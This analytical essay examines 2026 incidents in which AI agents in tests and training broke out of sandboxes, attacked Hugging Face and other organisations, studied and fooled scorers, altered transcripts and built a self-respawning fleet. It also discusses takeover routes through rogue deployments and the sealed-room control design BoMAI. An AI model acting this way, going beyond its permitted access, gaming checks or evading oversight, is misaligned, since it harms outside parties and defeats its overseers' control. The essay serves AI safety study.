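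The most obvious thing these cases share is a faulty test set-up. ExploitGym contained impossible tasks, Anthropic's machines had an internet connection they weren't supposed to have, and AISI had misconfigured some prompts so that agents wrongly believed there was no solution within the rules. An agent that wants to pass an impossible task gains nothing from honest work, so it has a reason to tamper even when tampering is unlikely to succeed.

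But different models reacted differently to similar faults. By AISI's figures, agents took unsanctioned action in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. These runs weren't fully independent, since later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, and the comparison would be unfair if Mythos 5 had received more of the faulty prompts. Even so, in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside. A bad set-up gives an agent an opportunity, and often a motive, to take unsanctioned action, but it doesn't determine whether the agent will do so.

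Confusion over what was in scope explains some of the remaining cases. Anthropic's research model stopped once it was no longer confused. The model in the training contest had two conflicting sets of instructions. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. Confusion doesn't explain the ExploitGym agents, who wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and then attacked it. It also doesn't fully explain why the contest model spent an hour defeating a restriction, since a restriction like that is fairly good evidence of what the operators want.

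Training may have made the agents less likely to give up. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence, and during part of that training, agents could leave one another notes and reach the internet through the package server. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This is the process Cotra worried about. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspects the key to what went wrong is that the trouble started in a training run rather than in a test of a finished model.

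Persistence alone doesn't explain why so many agents studied the scorer, because a persistent agent that wanted to break into its target honestly would have kept studying the target. We also need to suppose that the agents cared about the scorer's verdict, at least once they were stuck. Kokotajlo's if-else compromise fits this well. The ExploitGym transcripts don't show what the same agents would have wanted from tasks they could do.

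Even here, a goal about the score isn't the only possible explanation. The agents had been told in their instructions that they would fail if they used the wrong method, so an agent with a distorted idea of obedience might try to look as if it had used the right one. A goal about the score also explains the other cases poorly. Anthropic's research model gave up its chance of the flag, and the model in the contest already had its result when it went to such trouble to publish it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* calls its agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which is true but doesn't identify the goal those actions served.

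For ExploitGym, I think the best explanation is that the agents wanted a passing score and training had made them very persistent, and that tasks they couldn't complete brought this out. One could test this directly by giving the same agents the same impossible tasks and telling them truthfully that nobody checks how they got the flag. Agents that want a passing score should submit the flag and stop. If they kept exploring Hugging Face, persistence or curiosity would be a better explanation. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have run this test on the main model because they had no access to it.

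### Getting a result and keeping one

Nearly all of these cases bear on the control argument rather than the protection argument, because most of the agents had no finished result to lose. In Anthropic's and AISI's cases and the contest submission, the goal was to get a flag, solve a challenge or publish a result.

The ExploitGym agents used copies and successors to protect their work, which didn't require the agents themselves to survive. Their sandboxes sometimes reset without warning, so agents backed up their notes on the message board. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. When a file that one team needed disappeared from the package server, another agent on the team uploaded its own copy. The permanent account that an agent created in June might be another example, since it would outlast a single run. On 19 July, agents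 running a different internal model used material left over from the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access to the server, but OpenAI's report doesn't establish that anyone had left it for them.

There is more evidence against a general drive to survive. Several agents volunteered for experiments they knew might end their runs, and some tried to cause resets a self-protective agent would have avoided. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen login details, some of the remaining agents just waited or reported the loss to the board.

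From the earlier calculation, we would expect no stronger protection in runs that lasted days at most, so its absence tells us little about an agent whose tests have to keep passing for years. The cases also don't establish the further step Cotra argues for, from reaching into a host to taking lasting control of it.

| Host layer | How far the agents reached | Apparent aim | Argument it bears on |
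|---|---|---|---|
| Files and processes | ExploitGym agents altered small parts of their transcripts and backed up their notes | A convincing record, and notes that would survive a reset | Control for the transcripts, protection for the notes |
| Machines and connected services | OpenAI's package server and research systems, Hugging Face, three organisations in Anthropic's tests, and GitHub | Information about the scorer, a flag, or publication of a result | Control, with the permanent account as possible protection |
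| Buildings and power | No reported attempt | None | Neither |
| Operators | No reported attempt to influence the staff running a sandbox, but an agent in AISI's tests pressed an outside maintainer to approve code | A way to solve the challenge | Control |
| Owning institutions | Intrusions into companies' computers, but no reported attempt to influence their budgets, policies or decisions | None at this layer | Neither |

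## From an interest in the host to lasting power

Cotra sees the largest of the 2026 incidents as a long step towards AI systems that take over the companies running them. The argument that a sandboxed goal could lead to this combines three claims:

1. The goal gives the agent some reason to affect its host.
2. Acting on that reason is better for the agent than its other options.
3. The reason grows into one for holding power over operators and institutions.

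Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for all of them. If the coding agent's goal is to keep the tests passing, it has some reason to care who edits the time-zone table they depend on. It could lock the file, but keeping its own copy of the table in the repository is easier, and nobody would object. Even if locking the file were its best option, that would give it far less power than controlling the people who run the server.

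The alternatives also change how much risk is worth taking. In the earlier calculation, with the disk and power supply secure, locking out the operators was worthwhile if the chance of being caught was below about 7%. Suppose the agent can instead ask the operators to check with the developer before switching anything off, and this halves the risk they pose. Over 1,000 days, the agent then expects about 895 green days if it only asks and 929 if it successfully locks them out. A lockout is now worth attempting only if the chance of being caught is below about 3.6%.

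### What a reason for lasting power needs

Lasting power is useful to an agent only if its goal outlasts the run. An agent told to make the tests pass today gains nothing from holding the server's passwords next year. It might still take the passwords for the afternoon and leave nobody able to recover them, so an agent with a short-term goal could do lasting damage even though it has no reason to seek lasting control.

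More of the result, or a surer result, also has to count as better. The suite has only four hundred tests, but the agent can keep raising the probability that they all pass. If going from 99.9% to 99.99% counts as an improvement, there is always another threat to deal with. The developer could instead ask for any probability above 99%, and an agent that had reached it would gain nothing from further precautions. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critique of the argument that AI threatens human survival, Grace (2022) grants that maximising many utility functions would lead an agent to want control of almost everything, except for functions that are easy to satisfy and those that cover only the near future.

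Other people must also be able to undo the result. The operators can delete the repository, but they can't delete copies held by dozens of independent libraries. An agent that cares about the message on the team's page is in a worse position, because anyone who can edit the page can change the message.

Finally, influence has to take little enough effort or carry little enough risk to be worth having. Holding power over an institution takes continuing work, because staff leave, auditors arrive and courts issue new orders. If each month of secret control carries a 1% chance of exposure, the chance of staying hidden for 1,000 days is only about 72%, even if the takeover goes perfectly.

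The goal of keeping the tests passing every night outlasts any single run, and it can easily meet the conditions about certainty and about other people undoing the result. The main obstacle is the effort and risk of seizing control. This is weak protection, because a more capable agent might find seizing control easier and safer.

### A sealed room with an operator inside

The most precise attempt to keep the claim about lasting power from applying to an agent limits how far ahead the agent's goal reaches. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that is "myopic" in that it tries to maximise only the reward in its current episode.

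BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is shut. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The operator can go out and act on what the agent has said only after the episode ends.

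BoMAI can affect the outside world only through its operator, and the episode's rewards are settled by the time the operator leaves, so even taking over the world would come too late to earn it more reward in that episode. In the causal diagram for an episode, no path runs from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to the rewards it maximizes, so it has no instrumental control incentive over the outside world. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis.

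BoMAI has to learn how the world works. It updates the probabilities of many possible models from experience and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions. These episodes are more likely when the agent expects to learn more from them, so they become rare as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

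Accurate predictions alone don't make the agent safe. Suppose its reward has always been the number the operator typed, and that number has always matched the one stored in a certain memory cell. Two models then fit the agent's experience equally well, one in which the typed number is the reward and one in which the stored number is. An agent using the second model would, in effect, have a goal about a record, and it might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell.

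To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. A model can use only ℓ cells of working memory to calculate what happens during an episode, but has unlimited memory for what happens between episodes. Its starting weight is proportional to

β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1

A model whose reward depends on what the agent's actions cause outside has to calculate those effects before it can produce the reward. This should take more memory. If it takes 20 extra cells and β is 0.5, the model starts with about a millionth of its rival's weight, other things being equal. If β is 0.99, it starts with 82%, so the penalty hardly matters.

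A model is "benign", roughly, if its rewards don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in the same episode have changed. The main safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) = 1

With a severe enough penalty, the designers can make it as likely as they wish that BoMAI will eventually become indifferent to power outside the room. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes this takes. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

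The result depends on the following assumptions:

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| No information leaves the room during an episode | The agent could use the outside world to raise its reward before the episode ends |
| The models the agent considers include the true one | Its predictions may never become accurate |
| Any accurate enough model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one | The agent may go on planning with a model in which outside power pays |
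| Nobody has tampered with the computer | The machine may no longer be running the algorithm in the proof |

The memory assumption is the least familiar of these. If a harmful model needed less memory than the true one, the penalty would favour it, and a more severe penalty would favour it more. Cohen and colleagues found that among agents scoring above the median on a public set of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This finding supports the assumption but is far from a test of it on models of a room and the world around it.

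Nobody can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers of practical systems can borrow its features.

Even an ideal BoMAI would have a reason to influence the operator in the room, because the operator's judgment determines its reward. A convincing answer benefits the agent whether or not the answer is right. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the agent, in a later episode, for the best argument against its earlier proposal, so that the operators gradually become better judges. They also consider an agent that threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, but note that the operator could make the threat empty by doing nothing in the outside world afterwards. This works only if the operator realizes it in time, since the agent collects its reward before the door opens.

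The developer of the coding agent could use such a room for a single repair. She would ask for a new version of the library, run the tests inside, give a score and leave with the code. She couldn't reward the agent there for keeping the tests passing every night, because the later results would arrive after the episode ended. Ruling out long-term goals like this removes the agent's reason to seek lasting power.

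*MONA* (2025) also relies on short-sighted optimisation. According to its full title, combining this with "non-myopic approval" can mitigate multi-step reward hacking. The method is closer to the supervisor's approval that Uesato and colleagues tested in REALab than to a sealed room.

### Reward in other agents' runs

BoMAI ignores what happens after an episode because its designers defined its objective that way. A language model's goals come from training, so dividing training into episodes doesn't guarantee that those goals will be limited to the current episode. A model that learned to pursue reward might pursue it only for its own run, or for every run of the same model. If the latter, it would have a reason to leave exploits for later copies.

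Training doesn't directly encourage a model to care about later runs, since what happens in them can't change the reward for the current one. But it may not remove that concern either, unless acting on it lowers the model's reward. Suppose several copies work on one repository. A copy that stops to help another loses reward if the developer scores each copy on its own part, but may gain reward if she scores the finished repository. A model may also start with a broad idea of itself, because much of the text it learned from refers to all its copies by one name.

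The developer could test for this by asking the coding agent, in a separate run, to report any exploit it has found, and rewarding it for honesty. Suppose an honest report earns 1, and hiding an exploit also earns 1 unless somebody notices, in which case it earns 0. If somebody notices 30% of the time, hiding the exploit lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.3. But an exploit that stays open adds 0.05 to the reward of each of the next 1,000 runs, or 50 in total. An agent that cares only about its present run would report the exploit, but one that values reward in other runs at 1% of its own would hide it, because 1% of 50 is 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 it expects to lose.

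Rewarding honest reports should push agents away from hiding exploits. But an agent that understood this might report honestly throughout training to preserve its wider concern, and start hiding exploits later.

Wijk and colleagues report some relevant evidence from the July 2026 transcripts. Agents left scripts running when they submitted their answers, and after many failures, one script sent back the start of the command that ran the scorer. Later agents used this to aim their own scripts more precisely. Another agent had promised to risk its target program in an experiment but tried to delay for two hours. It seems to have given in when a fellow agent argued that the information could "save hundreds".

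The board's methods also outlasted the agents that invented them. On 13 July, agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent an order. A later group rediscovered the board and adopted the practice. A project can therefore continue longer than any of its members, even if each agent mostly cares about its own run.

None of this shows that the agents wanted reward in other runs. OpenAI says it meant to isolate its agents in most training and evaluation settings, but let them delegate work to one another in a fraction of samples. In an interview with Cotra, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that shared rewards during training could explain why the agents helped one another. Cotra replied that their altruism had limits, because they would accept a loss only if it greatly helped the others. An agent that valued reward in other runs, though less than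 in its own, would behave this way, but so would one with a trained habit of cooperation.

Patel also asked why the agents cared so much about a test whose results wouldn't be used to train them. Cotra answered that developers would discard a model that made an effort only during training, because it would be useless. On this view, the goals a model learns in training will usually extend beyond training. But they may extend only to the tasks it is given, since a model can work hard on all of those without caring about any others.

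### A tendency is not a drive to use every means

Grace's main objection applies even to a system whose aims extend far into the future. A system may tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Only a system that consistently ranked all its options by one standard would take every opportunity, and no physical system has enough computation to be perfectly consistent. Grace calls real goal-directed systems "pseudo-agents". She imagines a range of them, from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also operates the windows, to a system that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

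A system near the thermostat end of this range could still be very useful. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. A coding agent built this way might have rules for missing libraries and failed tests, and a rule to stop when something blocks it. It could repair repositories reliably without considering who controls the server's budget. Its rules also wouldn't lead it to make itself more consistent.

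Grace thinks companies may not want the most single-minded systems they can build. If consistently pursuing a slightly wrong goal causes damage, buyers have a reason to prefer milder systems. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

People who expect capable agents to become more consistent reply with coherence arguments, which are meant to show that inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. It might pay a little to swap an apple for a pear, then to swap the pear for a banana, and then to swap the banana for an apple, ending with the fruit it started with and less money. An agent that notices this has a reason to repair its preferences, and enough repairs might bring it close to being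 a consistent maximiser. Competition between developers could also make agents more consistent if more consistent agents finish more tasks.

Grace broadly accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it must lead to a sensible, unified goal. In her example, an agent has the preferences

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

The agent notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but values bananas the same as oranges and therefore the same as pears. Grace guesses that repairs that fail like this are rarer than ones that help, but isn't sure. She adds that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and that a weak pressure might take too long to matter.

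In 2022, Grace guessed that machine learning was producing something more like the robot with its rules. That description fits the July agents poorly. They had several competing ideas about how the scorer worked, ran experiments to choose between them and made backup plans. Cotra told Patel that training seemed to have reinforced parts of the plan, such as using the package server as a message board, but couldn't have reinforced all of it, since the agents hadn't attacked Hugging Face in training.

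But the agents weren't consistent maximisers either. Those that aimed for a passing score gave little thought to the people who could end the project. Their behaviour was near the maximising end of Grace's range when they studied the scorer, but much nearer the thermostat when they dealt with people.

### How far towards a takeover

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra judged that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. No scale exists for measuring that distance, and her judgment rests on how quickly several things had changed, especially how many agents worked together, how far ahead they planned and how ready they were to deceive.

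In a typical earlier case of cheating, an agent spent minutes finding and editing the tests it was supposed to pass. METR had also seen one agent spend a few hours trying to hack into METR's systems to restore a service it had accidentally crashed. The July projects lasted days, and Cotra thinks the agents were willing to start projects that might take weeks.

She was also struck by how often the agents gathered resources without a definite plan for using them. For example, they could already reach the internet through OpenAI's package server, but they also broke into a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, because it gave them easier access. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, although better internet access was also useful for the work they were already doing.

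Cotra's route from cheating to takeover begins with a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on a company's computers without the company's knowledge. The July agents each had a fixed computing budget and, as far as the investigators know, couldn't start more agents during the period studied. If the agents had been able to, she argues, they would probably have launched unmonitored copies to help them cheat. A rogue deployment could recruit newer models as the company produced them, interfere with monitoring, and tamper with training data. Meanwhile, the company would be handing more of its research to AI systems, and governments might come to depend on them too. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment within about six months, but she doesn't give a date for the later steps.

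She acknowledges that the agents barely thought about people, and that those that gained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July were so conspicuous that security staff quickly shut them down. But she thinks this carelessness may have come from what they happened to read. If the paper on ExploitGym had described human transcript reviewers instead of an automated scorer, the agents would probably have put the same effort into deceiving people. Nobody has been able to check this, because OpenAI has closed off the main model even to its own researchers.

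Others see a narrow task that the agents pursued too hard. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) that the system pursued its assigned goal in an unexpected way but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that no agent went "rogue", since these systems exist to get around restrictions and break into servers. He blames OpenAI's sloppiness. OpenAI also emphasises persistence in its technical report, in a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), and adds that some agents took greater risks as they spent more effort on reasoning.

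Newport's argument explains why the agents had the skills for the attack, but not why they attacked a company they knew was outside their task. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point is harder to dismiss, and Cotra could accept much of it, since she also thinks most of the agents wanted a passing score. She and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree about what such a narrow goal could lead to. If the agents cared only about passing, they had no reason to keep power once their tasks were over, so Cotra's route to lasting power depends on something else keeping a rogue deployment going.

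She suggests that a group created to help others cheat could gradually become one that works to preserve itself. Patel adds a form of natural selection, in which the AI systems that remain are those that spread across poorly secured computers. In both accounts, agents could gain lasting power even if none wanted it at the start. Short-term goals also offer less protection, because the agents that survive needn't have the goals their developers trained.

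The July attack included one sign of persistence. According to Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Patel, the agents had built a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines, so deleting individual processes wouldn't have stopped it. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. But the attack depended on agents running at OpenAI, and activity had already fallen sharply after many of them stopped.

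An experiment could help decide between the two readings. In a securely isolated copy of the July set-up, researchers would give a group of agents impossible tasks and an easy way to start more copies. They would then cancel every task and tell the agents, truthfully, that no further score depended on their work. If the agents cared only about passing, the copies should stop. If they kept gaining access and recruiting newer models, that would be evidence of the change Cotra fears.
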